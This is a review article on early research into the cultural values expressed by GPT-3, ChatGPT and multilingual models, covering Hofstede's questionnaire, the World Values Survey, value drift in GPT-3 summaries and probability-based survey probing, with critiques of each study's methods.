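# Early studies of cultural values in GPT-3 and ChatGPT: text summaries, Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey

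## The value surveys and the language models that were tested

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a very large body of text. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups began to study whose cultural values these programs express. Cultural values are what people in a society tend to consider important or right, and social scientists usually report them as national averages from surveys. Three studies became the best known. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) had OpenAI's GPT-3 rework texts from several countries and used a values survey only to interpret the results. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word. *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*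 (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT a questionnaire.

The usual summary of this early work is that the models leaned towards American values. Whether the studies support that summary depends a good deal on two surveys that social scientists designed for people to answer.

### Hofstede's six scores

The questionnaire that Arora and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used goes back to Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who in the 1970s had access to more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM in 40 countries. Hofstede, in *The concept of culture*, recalls trying at first to analyse the answers person by person. After a long struggle he found that they made much more sense as country averages. His 1980 book compared countries on four dimensions, and he later added two more. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, give the common reading of all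 six, roughly as follows:

- Power distance: how far the less powerful members of a society accept and expect that power is unequal.
- Individualism: how far people have to look after only themselves and their immediate families.
- Masculinity: how far a society prefers achievement, assertiveness and material reward.
- Uncertainty avoidance: how uncomfortable people feel with uncertain and ambiguous situations.
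- Long-term orientation: how far a society encourages thrift and education as preparation for the future.
- Indulgence: how freely people may follow their desires to enjoy life and have fun.

The current version of the questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013, has 24 questions about values and six about the respondent. Every value question has five possible answers. In the first block, as Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) sets it out, respondents imagine an ideal job and rate its features from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). Four questions go into each dimension. For power distance the formula is

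power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

where each m is a group's mean answer to the question with that number. Question 7 concerns the importance of being consulted by one's boss, and question 2 the importance of having a boss one can respect. In question 20 respondents estimate how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). In question 23 they agree (1) or disagree (5) that an organisation should at all costs avoid giving some subordinates two bosses. Since 1 stands for the greatest importance, a high m07 means that people care little about being consulted, and this raises the score. So does frequent fear of the boss.

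Suppose one group averages 2.5 on question 7, 1.8 on question 2, 3.2 on question 20 and 2.4 on question 23. Its score is 35 × 0.7 + 25 × 0.8 = 44.5, plus C. Another group, with averages of 2.0, 1.9, 2.6 and 2.8, gets 35 × 0.1 − 25 × 0.2 = −1.5, plus C. The groups are 46 points apart whatever C is.

C is a constant that the researcher picks separately for each dimension. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, explain that it can shift a set of scores into the range from 0 to 100, or anchor new data to Hofstede's older data, without changing any comparison between nations. Nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, follow Bulté and Rigouts Terryn in concluding that the distance between a model's score and a country's published score therefore has no determinate value.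 For example, a model's score of −1.5 on power distance cannot be called close to the published American score of 40 or far from it.

Asseri and Asseri pass on a stricter warning from the questionnaire's manual. Researchers should compare only samples that match in everything except nationality, and should not compare new scores with the published ones. Hofstede defended this rule in a 2013 article, *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, against two researchers who had surveyed 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in Sharjah. They were surprised that the students' scores did not equal those of IBM's Arab employees from around 1970. Hofstede replied that the two groups were not comparable, and that only similar scores would have justified surprise. New groups usually reproduce the differences between countries, but cannot be expected to reproduce the country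 scores themselves.

The scores also do not describe individuals. The manual recommends at least 50 respondents per country, and *Multidimensional Versus Unidimensional Measures in Assessing National Culture Values* notes that applying the country indices to individuals "was never the intended use". A single answer can change one person's score too much. If a respondent circles 3 instead of 2 on question 7, their power distance rises by 35 points, which is most of the gap between the published scores of the United States (40) and China (80).

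A language model fits this design badly because it is not a sample of 50 people and has no age or occupation to match with other respondents'. Masoud and colleagues had to assume answers to the six personal questions. For example, they entered "nongender" for gender, "not applicable" for age and, when the questions were in English, American for nationality.

### The World Values Survey

The other survey, the World Values Survey, is much broader. A nonprofit network of researchers has run it since 1981 in waves several years apart to track how values change, revising the questionnaire each time. Interviewers question samples of the adult population, mostly in person or by telephone. Arora and colleagues report that the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2020, covered 57 countries, while Johnson and colleagues report 120 countries for the survey as a whole.

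The World Values Survey covers trust, religion, migration, corruption, security, science, politics and private morality. Respondents say, for example, whether they would mind neighbours who speak another language, whether army rule is a good thing, and whether they have ever joined a peaceful demonstration. Results are reported for each question, without a formula or a constant to choose, so they are easier to compare with a model's answer on a particular topic.

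The Inglehart–Welzel map, created by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, summarizes World Values Survey results by placing each country on a scatter plot with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and a say in public decisions.

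### What a national average can and cannot carry

Critics have objected for decades that both surveys reduce a country to a number. An average for India or the United States may describe few of the people who live there. The management scholar Brendan McSweeney is among the best-known critics of Hofstede on this point. Gerlach and Eriksson list the main complaints: Hofstede's respondents were mostly well-paid, highly educated male office workers at one American company, and his method ignores variation within a nation and treats national culture as fixed.

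Hofstede's defenders have a fair answer to the complaint about IBM. Employees of one company resemble each other in many ways, so the differences that remain between countries are more likely to be national. Surveys that asked other people different questions also found similar patterns. The *Online Supplementary Materials* for *Individualism-Collectivism* compare 37 countries and report that Hofstede's individualism scores correlate at 0.70 with indices from the World Values Survey, at 0.71 with a measure from GLOBE, a large study of managers, and at 0.79 with one by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations are evidence against the charge that the individualism scores are an accident of one company, but they don't address the charge that averages hide variation, because all these measures are averages too.

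A second weakness is that the agreement concerns the published *scores*, most of which come from older questionnaires. I think this matters more for the language model studies than the dispute over averages.

Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of the 2013 scales to 22,863 people, most of them students, in 57 countries. The resulting country scores correlated with the published ones at only 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence. Answers to the four questions within a scale were also barely correlated with each other. Using only young female students, to make the country samples more alike, improved the results little. If people's own answers to these questions do not reproduce the published scores, a model's failure to reproduce them is weak evidence that it misrepresents anyone.

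*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) lists an individualism score of 91 for the United States, the highest of the nine countries it lists. The Culture Factor, the firm that publishes the scores, has revised this one. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the original may have been too high because the IBM sample consisted mostly of white Americans.

### The models and their training text

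The three studies tested quite different programs. Arora and colleagues used masked-word models, which learn by guessing words hidden in sentences. The best known of them, Multilingual BERT, learned from Wikipedia articles in 102 languages. Given a sentence with a gap, such a model gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary rather than a conversational reply.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, predicts the next word and so can continue any text. The early version that Johnson and colleagues tested was close to a pure base model, meaning a model trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or chat. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is a successor of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and the training makes the kind of answers they prefer more likely. An American lean in ChatGPT could therefore come from the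 original training text or from this later stage, and a questionnaire alone cannot show which.

About 60% of GPT-3's training text came from a filtered archive of the web, and the rest from linked web pages, books and English Wikipedia. Johnson and colleagues set its languages beside those of the internet and of the world's people:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training text | English 93% | French 1.8% | German 1.5% | Spanish 0.8% | Italian 0.6% |
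| Internet, 2021 | English 44.9% | Russian 7.2% | German 5.9% | Chinese 4.6% | Japanese 4.5% |
| First languages, 2019 | Mandarin 12% | Spanish 6% | English 5% | Hindi 4.4% | Bengali 4% |

English had 1,348 million speakers, including those who speak it as a second language, or about one person in six worldwide. Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali were not among the five most common languages in GPT-3's training text, so each made up less than 0.6% of it.

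These figures suggested a hypothesis that *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2022 study, states explicitly: a model that learns mainly from one cultural or linguistic context, particularly from American sources, will reflect the mainstream values of that context in what it writes. The hypothesis is plausible, but the 93% refers to language, not country. Indians, Nigerians and Australians also write in English, and the figures don't show how much of the English text came from the United States.

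Multilingual models, by contrast, were expected to give different answers in different languages if, for example, the German text they were trained on carries German values and the Urdu text carries Pakistani ones.

### Comparing a model with a survey

Because the constants are unknown, researchers often compare the order of countries and leave the size of the scores aside. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two lists put the same items in the same order, from 1 (identical) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). Here are the published individualism scores of five countries beside invented scores from a model:

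| Country | Published score | Rank | Model's score | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 1 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 67 | 2 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 46 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Brazil | 38 | 4 | −20 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 20 | 5 | −10 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n items and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is this sum. Here that is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The unknown constant does not affect the result, because adding 50, for example, to all the model's scores would leave their ranks the same.

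The constant C drops out only when the list ranks countries on a single dimension. Ranking the six dimensions within one country involves six constants, and choosing a larger C for long-term orientation can move it from the bottom of the list to the top. Short lists can also produce high correlations by chance. Five items have 120 possible orders, and 8 of them give a rank correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone produces a correlation that high about 7% of the time.

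How a researcher asks a survey question determines what the model's score represents. For example, one question is how important it is to have enough time for one's personal life. If the researcher asks it without mentioning any country, the model gives its default answer. The researcher can also use a language prompt, asking the question in Japanese to see whether the answer moves towards what Japanese people say. With a country prompt, the researcher asks, in any language, what the answer would be "for an average Japanese".

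A country prompt tests how well a model describes a nation. A model could do that accurately while its default answers stayed American, much as an American scholar could describe Japanese values without sharing them. Language somewhat affects even the default answers, since the question has to be asked in some language. When a language prompt shifts the answer, the translation may be responsible, because the official page for the questionnaire, *VSM 2013*, offers user-submitted translations without quality control.

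Asseri and Asseri measured all three in 2026 on JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed options and writes no text. With no country named, its answers in English were closer to those it gave as an American (61.5 points away) than to those it gave as a Saudi (111.0 points away), though still not very close to the American ones. When the researchers changed the described respondent from American to Saudi, the answers moved by 87% of the published difference between the two countries in English and 62% in Arabic, measured along the direction of that difference.

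## What GPT-3 did to texts from other countries

Johnson and colleagues, seven researchers with ties to about ten countries, had GPT-3 summarise short passages from laws, speeches and books. They compared the value expressed in each passage with the value expressed in its summary. They call a change between the two "value drift", and wanted to know whether drift tends to bring a text closer to values common in the United States.

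The group gained access to GPT-3 in spring 2021, when OpenAI admitted few academics, and tested Davinci, the largest version, that summer and autumn. Members picked well-known texts with a clear moral or political message from countries and languages they knew. They looked especially for messages that conflict with majority opinion in the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey. They tested non-English texts both in the original and in English translation.

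Since a base model only continues text, the prompt has to make a summary the likely continuation. The group used two templates from OpenAI. One adds "tl;dr:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after the passage, as people online often do before a summary. The other presents the passage as something a second grader, about seven years old, has asked about. The group read the outputs together, decided whether the value had changed, and looked for survey figures that might explain any change.

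The researchers worked from moral value pluralism, the view that there are several legitimate values, that they can conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. This view allows that some values may be more coherent or suit a situation better than others. The researchers therefore described whose values a summary expressed, without judging them right or wrong.

### The Australian firearms law

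After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia tightened its gun laws. The test passage comes from the opening of a firearms act of that year. It makes owning a gun a privilege that depends on public safety and lists the act's aims, which include a ban on automatic and self-loading rifles and shotguns, with exceptions, and a rule that owners must prove a "genuine reason" for having a gun.

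One of GPT-3's summaries begins with these two measures, then calls them the first step towards "the confiscation of all firearms, and the end of the right to self-defense" and urges Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill. The summary puts gun ownership above public safety, the reverse of the original passage.

Johnson and colleagues set these figures beside the output:

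| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Have carried a knife, gun or other weapon for security | 28.3% | 4.7% |
| Freedom matters more than security | 69.5% | 51.2% |
| Security matters more than freedom | 28.3% | 46.5% |
| Civilian firearms per 100 people | 120.5 | about 14 |

Guns clearly matter more in American life, but the group also cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which only 47% of Americans put protecting gun rights above controlling gun ownership. The figure was 81% among Republicans and 21% among Democrats. The summary therefore matches the views of Republicans much better than the national average.

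The reversal was also rare, appearing in one of six runs in the counts from 2026. Four runs kept the original value reasonably well, and one produced text blaming the Greens. The Greens hold seats in Australia's parliament, so that text may well draw on Australian politics.

The way Johnson and colleagues present the reversed summary makes it look a little worse than it was. In the preprint, they shortened the summary's list of banned weapons to "ban all [guns]". In 2026 they restored the wording but left the act's list of aims out of the results table, so GPT-3 appears to have invented the ban. The first sentence of the output was a fair summary of the act, and only the warning and call to action that follow it are drift.

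### De Beauvoir, Merkel and French secularism

The preprint gave almost no counts for single texts. The journal version supplies them:

| Text | Runs | Kept the value | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 | 1 reversed it, 1 blamed the Greens |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 | 6 changed it |
| Angela Merkel on refugees, 2015 | 20 | 6 | 10 drifted, 5 were nonsensical or irrelevant |
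| French report on secularism | 12 | 1 | most drifted to some degree |
| UN convention on women's rights | 8 | 7 | 1 attacked the UN |

The figures for Merkel add up to 21. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), gives five faithful outputs instead of six, for a total of 20.

De Beauvoir's passage mocks the average Western man's ideal of a woman who resists just enough to make her surrender flattering. One summary turned this into the dating advice that nice men are boring and women like dangerous ones. This is the group's best example after the firearms law, because the "nice guy" is a stock figure in American talk about dating.

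Another output copied the passage and added "This text is a call to rape." To connect this with American values, the group cites an Ipsos survey in which 25% of Americans, but only 8% of French respondents, agreed that women often invent or exaggerate claims of abuse or rape. The connection is hard to see, because someone who doubts women's reports of rape would hardly be quicker to find a call to rape in a book. In 2022 the group took the added sentence to express the view that sexually liberated women are promiscuous, but by 2026 they took it to accuse de Beauvoir of endorsing the fantasy she criticises. The second reading is much more convincing, but it describes a failure to notice irony, which is not specifically American.

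Merkel's passage says that most Germans have fortunately never known the exhaustion and fear of refugees, and that Germany must treat those who arrive according to principles from its constitution. Johnson and colleagues describe the value it expresses as a duty of financially stable countries to take in refugees. That fits Merkel's policy, but the passage as they print it doesn't state this duty. It also doesn't contain her famous "Wir schaffen das" ("We can do it"), although they say it does. GPT-3 therefore had less to preserve in its summary than a reader who remembers the speech might assume.

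Some of the outputs still plainly contradict Merkel. One consists of three sentences in favour of limiting immigration. Another, which the group counts as drift, is more doubtful. It begins with a fair summary (refugees have often been through terrible things, and we should help them), then closes the quotation marks and continues "I then went on to explain to him" that Germany cannot take in everyone. "Him" is presumably the second grader from the template, so GPT-3 seems to have finished the summary and gone on with the story of an adult talking to a child.

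The group traces these outputs to American rhetoric about immigration, particularly under the first Trump administration. German sources would explain them at least as well. Many Germans were calling for a limit on immigration in 2015, and the second output distinguishes asylum from refugee protection, as German law does. The survey figures don't support the group's explanation either. The group reports that 32% of Americans *agreed* that immigration increases unemployment, while 49.9% of Germans *disagreed*. Up to half of the Germans may therefore have agreed, which would be a larger share than among Americans.

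The group did predict how GPT-3 would change the French text, a passage from a 2003 official report presenting secularism as a value that unites the nation and protects individual freedom. They expected GPT-3 to recast it in terms of security or individual rights, as they think Americans would. One English output indeed says that France is not a democracy and wants to ban religious symbols in public places. A French output says that many people see Muslims as a threat to France and that one must be careful of them. The group explains both as American, although the first criticizes restrictions on believers and the second encourages suspicion of them. They attribute the first to devotion to religious freedom and the second to fears after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But both positions also appear in France's own disputes about Islam.

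### The texts that kept their message

In the preprint, Johnson and colleagues name three texts whose values GPT-3 preserved. One was a speech by Tarana Burke, the American founder of the #MeToo movement. Another was a Colombian Indigenous manifesto, but GPT-3 mostly repeated the input, which would preserve any text's values. GPT-3 did best on the third, a passage about AI and the climate from a draft recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

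The journal version made this a second finding, that GPT-3 is less likely to change the values in texts negotiated by many countries. The group suggests this may be because the values in such texts are spread across many cultural viewpoints, or because their careful wording leaves less room for reinterpretation. The main evidence is the UN convention on women's rights, which says that women and men have the same right to decide on the number and spacing of their children.

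In 2022 the group listed the same convention among the texts that had drifted. They wrote that the outputs leaned towards "pro-life" opinions, and noted that 61.8% of American respondents chose the lower half of a ten-point scale on whether abortion can be justified. In 2026 they reported that seven of eight outputs kept the value very well. None of the eight excerpts they printed opposes abortion, and one calls it a human right, which goes further than the convention does. They cited the 61.8% again, this time as an American attitude that had not changed the text's value in the outputs. They went back to the raw data in 2025 and may have corrected a mistake, but the 2026 article neither mentions the earlier result nor explains the change.

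The preprint also reports fewer runs per test than the article, three to five rather than six to twelve, although both describe the tests of 2021. Both give cost as the reason for the limit.

The outputs printed in Johnson's thesis also give only partial support to her finding that GPT-3 tended to preserve the values in the UNESCO text. The passage obliges everyone involved in AI to reduce its environmental impact. Johnson says drift would soften this obligation into a general story of technological promise. Three of the seven outputs she prints do not mention AI's own environmental impact. In one of those three, GPT-3 wrote only that AI's future is bright but "not without its challenges".

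### Was the drift American?

The way the group chose its texts makes this hard to answer. If the group picked a text because its message is far from American opinion, almost any change to the message will bring it closer. A fair test would also need American texts, with a count of how often GPT-3 shifts their values towards those of, say, France or Germany.

The study includes two American speeches. GPT-3's summaries kept the message of Burke's speech but not that of Malcolm X's "The Ballot or the Bullet" (1964). Malcolm X argued that both parties had deceived Black voters, but the summaries repeatedly called the Democrats the party of slavery and the Ku Klux Klan. This claim is familiar from American party politics, so the output has an American source. But the example also shows that American texts can lose their message. One could reply that Malcolm X was himself far from the American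 mainstream. In that case, the summaries would be shifting from radical opinions towards common ones, which is a different claim from the one in the paper's title. The preprint adds that drift was often weaker for American authors, but gives no numbers.

Poor comprehension could explain many of the changes. Johnson and colleagues report that GPT-3 became less reliable the further a language was from English. Given a Lithuanian president's speech about Soviet deportations, it wrote of "punishments of respect". A model that misunderstands a passage will often change the value expressed in it, even without any cultural influence. The group excluded incoherent, nonsensical and unresponsive outputs from the analysis, which removes the clearest signs of misunderstanding. Excluding them also makes drift look more common. By the thesis's count, ten of Merkel's 20 outputs drifted, which is half of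 the total but two-thirds of the 15 that made sense. Poor comprehension is a weaker explanation for the firearms output, which starts by getting the law right.

The people who chose the texts also judged the outputs, in a joint discussion. They knew the hypothesis, so their expectations could have influenced their judgments. Raters who did not know the hypothesis or where each text came from could have judged the outputs separately, and the researchers could have reported how often the raters agreed.

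The group also matched survey questions to the outputs afterwards, and in a survey with hundreds of questions it is easy to find one that fits. After a Spanish minister's Pride speech, for example, GPT-3 wrote that LGBTI people are not feminists. The group explained this by citing an average of 44.3% of American respondents who did not trust the women's movement, but gave no Spanish figure for comparison.

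### What a single output can prove

Johnson and colleagues expect to be accused of cherry-picking. They call their method "beachcombing", meaning that they collected telling examples from whatever GPT-3 produced, and they say these examples are illustrations, not a representative sample. They also argue that rare outputs matter, because a fault that appears once in six runs will appear very often when millions of people use a model.

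This is a good defence of a modest claim. A summary that turns a gun law into a campaign against it is a serious fault even if it is uncommon, and it doesn't take a large sample to show that GPT-3 could produce one. But six runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it did so. With one reversal in six, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.4% to 64%.

The journal version nevertheless makes claims about frequency and direction. Its abstract says that drift follows "predictable cultural axes", and its discussion says that GPT-3 frequently reinterpreted texts through distinctly American frames. The preprint was less consistent. Its title states that the ghost in the machine has an American accent, and it reports that altered values often moved towards majority values in the United States, but its conclusion suggests only that the ghost "just may have an American accent".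 That cautious wording suited the evidence better, and the counts published since do not justify a stronger claim. The article also defines the accent as a preference for autonomy, individual rights, market logic and a libertarian outlook. The firearms output fits this definition well, but a call to limit immigration does not obviously fit.

Researchers can't settle the matter by running the original model again. OpenAI kept changing GPT-3 without warning while the group was testing it, and in July 2021 the group noticed that its answers had improved markedly. OpenAI later told customers, in a message quoted in the forum post *PSA*, that it would shut down davinci and other older models on January 4, 2024. OpenAI's model page, *davinci-002*, describes the replacement as another base model, with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. Researchers can give it the same passages, but its summaries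 would not show what the 2021 model tended to do.

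## Survey questions answered through word probabilities

Johnson and colleagues had to read every summary and judge whether the value it expressed had changed. Arora and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't require this judgment, so they used the probabilities a model assigns to words. Their preprint appeared in 2022 and the final paper in 2023.

### From a survey question to a score

Arora and colleagues rewrote Hofstede's question about time for one's personal life as a fill-in-the-blank probe: "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ____." They then compared the probabilities of "important" and "unimportant" in the blank. The score is the natural logarithm of the first probability minus that of the second. If "important" has a probability of 8% and "unimportant" 0.4%, the score is ln 0.08 − ln 0.004, or about 3.0. Equal probabilities give 0, and a negative score means "unimportant"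 is more likely.

The researchers treated the other 23 questions the same way, along with 238 from the World Values Survey. They filled in the answer word before translating each sentence into 13 languages with Google's translation service, so that the grammar would fit, and then located the translated word and hid it. They chose languages whose speakers live mostly in one country or a small region, and let each stand for one country: Romanian, Greek, Serbian, Turkish, German, Farsi (Iran), Urdu (Pakistan), Bengali (Bangladesh), Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog (the Philippines), Vietnamese and Korean (South Korea).

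The researchers used Hofstede's formulas to convert the 24 scores into his six dimensions. For the World Values Survey, they averaged the scores within each of 11 topics, such as migration and security. They then calculated rank correlations with the survey results across the 13 countries.

The Hofstede part may contain a mistake. People answer 1 when personal time is of the utmost importance, so the formula subtracts this answer when it calculates individualism. Arora and colleagues say that their score rises with the highest-numbered answer, which would be "unimportant", but in their list of examples it rises with "important". If the list shows what they calculated, a high probability for "important" lowers individualism, and the correlations with Hofstede's scores have the wrong sign, though their size would be the same.

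### Differences between languages, but no match with the surveys

| | mBERT | XLM | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Filtered web pages |
| Country pairs that differ significantly, World Values Survey | 51% | 46% | 42% |
| Country pairs that differ significantly, Hofstede | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Correlations with the World Values Survey, by topic | −0.34 to 0.50 | −0.30 to 0.37 | −0.38 to 0.21 |
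| Correlations with Hofstede's scores, by dimension | −0.44 to 0.37 | −0.30 to 0.16 | −0.22 to 0.38 |

The answers clearly differed by language, at least on the World Values Survey questions. Arora and colleagues attribute the low percentages for Hofstede's questionnaire to the test, which had only six numbers per country.

A difference in scores between languages may not reflect a difference in values. If "unimportant" is a rarer word in Korean than in German, Korean will get higher scores on every question that uses it. Hofstede's formulas cancel much of this effect because they mostly subtract the score for one question about importance from the score for another, but averaging the scores within a survey topic does not.

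Comparisons between the models also suggest that something other than values affected their answers. The models agreed little on Hofstede's dimensions. The country rankings from mBERT and XLM, both trained on Wikipedia, correlated at 0.67 for indulgence but at −0.41 for masculinity. On the World Values Survey topics, 13 of the 33 correlations between models were significant, with a high of 0.83, but none of the 33 correlations between the models and the survey was significant. So the models had something in common that the survey doesn't measure, possibly the wording, since all three received the same translated sentences.

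None of the 51 main correlations with the two surveys was significant. The strongest, 0.50, was mBERT's on science and technology. With 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten. The results therefore rule out a consistently close match, but not a moderate one. A close match with Hofstede's scores would be hard to achieve anyway, since even people's own answers reproduced three of the six dimensions poorly in Gerlach and Eriksson's data.

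Of the 180 results in the paper's appendix, 15 are significant, where chance alone would produce about nine. Seven of the 15 come from a check in which Arora and colleagues scored only one word of each pair. The largest is a correlation of 0.73 between mBERT's masculinity scores and Hofstede's, using only words like "unimportant" and "disagree". If the words measured a value, their opposites should rank the countries in the opposite order, but using only the opposite words also gave a positive correlation, of 0.46.

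The other eight compare rankings of dimensions or topics within a single country. XLM-R's ranking of the six dimensions for Pakistan matches Hofstede's almost perfectly (0.99), while XLM's ranking for Turkey is nearly the reverse of his (−0.83). As explained earlier, a ranking of the dimensions depends on six constants that nobody has published.

This study could not have found an American skew, although it is often mentioned alongside Johnson and colleagues' as evidence of one. Its cases did not include the United States or English. Arora and colleagues used English only to write the probes, because it is spoken in too many countries to represent any one of them. They also did not test whether the answers in the 13 languages were closer to American survey results than to local ones. The study shows that the answers did not match the surveys, but the mismatch could be in any direction.

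### Single words, translations and countries

Reducing each question to two opposite words loses a lot of detail. "Attending peaceful demonstrations is something I have ____ done" comes with "always" and "never", although hardly anyone always attends demonstrations. Other probes concern the respondent's health or drug sales in the neighbourhood, though a model has no body or neighbourhood. Arora and colleagues tried adding synonyms to make the scores more robust, but the synonyms often made the sentence ungrammatical or consisted of several words.

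The need for single-word labels probably spoiled some of the data. XLM-R's individualism score is exactly 0.00 for both Malaysia and Indonesia. All four individualism questions concern importance, and both countries' languages express "unimportant" in two words, *tidak penting*. If the procedure kept only *penting* ("important") as the label for both answers, it compared a word with itself, so the result had to be zero.

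The translations seem to have been good. Native speakers of six of the 13 languages rated 26 sentences from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.64 for grammar and 4.73 for meaning. Bengali scored lowest, with 4.04 for meaning. But these ratings don't measure whether the hidden word is the one a native speaker would expect, and the survey score depends entirely on that word.

Using a language to represent a country works better for Greek than for Urdu. Fewer than one in ten Pakistanis speak Urdu as their first language, and tens of millions of Indians also speak it. Arora and colleagues point out that the people who write Wikipedia in a given language are a small, unrepresentative group. Encyclopedia articles are also unlikely to show what their writers consider important in life.

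In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) later repeated the test on three sizes of Google's mT5, using 237 of the World Values Survey probes in translations they describe as professional. The answers again correlated poorly with the survey. The three sizes chose the same word about 80% of the time, more often than the different models Arora and colleagues compared, though two models choosing at random would agree half the time.

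Choenni and colleagues also found that the answers were easy to change. They trained the models further on only 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia, news articles, the Bible or the Quran, and between 7% and 43% of the answers flipped. Even the Wikipedia sentences, which the researchers chose as neutral, flipped answers.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Two other studies from 2023 also used probabilities, and both included the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested a chat model built by their employer, Anthropic. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. Their prompt ended just before the answer letter, so they could use the model's probabilities for the letters as its distribution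 of answers.

For each question they compared this distribution, P, with the distribution of answers in a country, Q. The measure is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over the answer options. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The average over all questions is the model's similarity to that country.

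One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the similarity to the model is 0.55 for the United States, 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia. The model is closest to the Americans here, but its answer is far more one-sided than theirs, so the country with the highest similarity may still not be much like the model.

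By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This is much better evidence of a skew than anything in Arora and colleagues' study, although the skew is towards a group of countries, not just the United States. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because most of the training text was English and most of the human feedback came from North Americans. But the amount of training on human feedback made little difference to the result, so the text is the more likely cause.

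When the model was asked how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers became most similar to that country's, but it often exaggerated. For example, about 31% of both Americans and Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked about a Russian. It gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5% for the Russian, though 42.1% of Russians chose it.

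Durmus and colleagues also had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Native speakers rated the translations from 4.62 to 4.88 out of 5. The model's answers in these languages were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of the languages' speakers. In Turkish, for example, the model answered that people should have the right to publicly call for violent protests, while 57% of Turkish respondents thought the government should be able to prevent such calls. When asked in English how a Turk would answer, the model gave the majority's answer.

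### GPT-3's picture of moral norms by country

*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) used only English sentences, each naming a country. It compared, for instance, "In [country] getting a divorce is morally good" with the same sentence ending in "morally bad". The score is the log probability of the last word in the positive sentence minus that in the negative one, averaged over five such pairs. In one pair, "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", the last word is the same, so the score compares how probable "justifiable" is after "always" and after "never", not how probable "always" and "never" are themselves.

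GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.41 with the World Values Survey, across 19 topics and 55 countries, and at 0.50 with a Pew survey of eight topics in 40 countries. These figures overstate how well the scores captured differences between countries, because each combination of topic and country is one data point. A model that rates divorce as more acceptable than wife-beating will get a positive correlation even if it gives every country the same scores.

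The scores were more accurate for rich Western countries than for the rest. GPT-3 knew less about values in the other countries, but its errors did not all lean in a Western direction. It rated abortion, political violence and a man beating his wife as more acceptable than people in the other countries did, and homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable than people in rich Western countries did. The results became substantially worse when Ramezani and Xu reworded the sentences to begin with "People in [country] believe".

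### Whether another language brings other values

Later studies have tested many more languages and models, and they disagree about how much it helps to prompt a model in a country's own language. The most favourable result comes from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025). Liu and colleagues argued that the probabilities of answer letters are often badly calibrated, so they had models state a percentage for each answer instead. Across 144 World Values Survey questions and ten countries, they found that switching to a country's language brought the models' answers closer to that country's in over 82% of 240 comparisons.

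This contradicts Durmus and colleagues less than it seems to, because Liu and colleagues counted any move towards a country, while Durmus and colleagues also looked at whether the country became the closest one. Most of the moves were small. For China, switching from English to Chinese raised the average similarity from 0.812 to 0.837, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person gave 0.836, and doing both gave 0.859.

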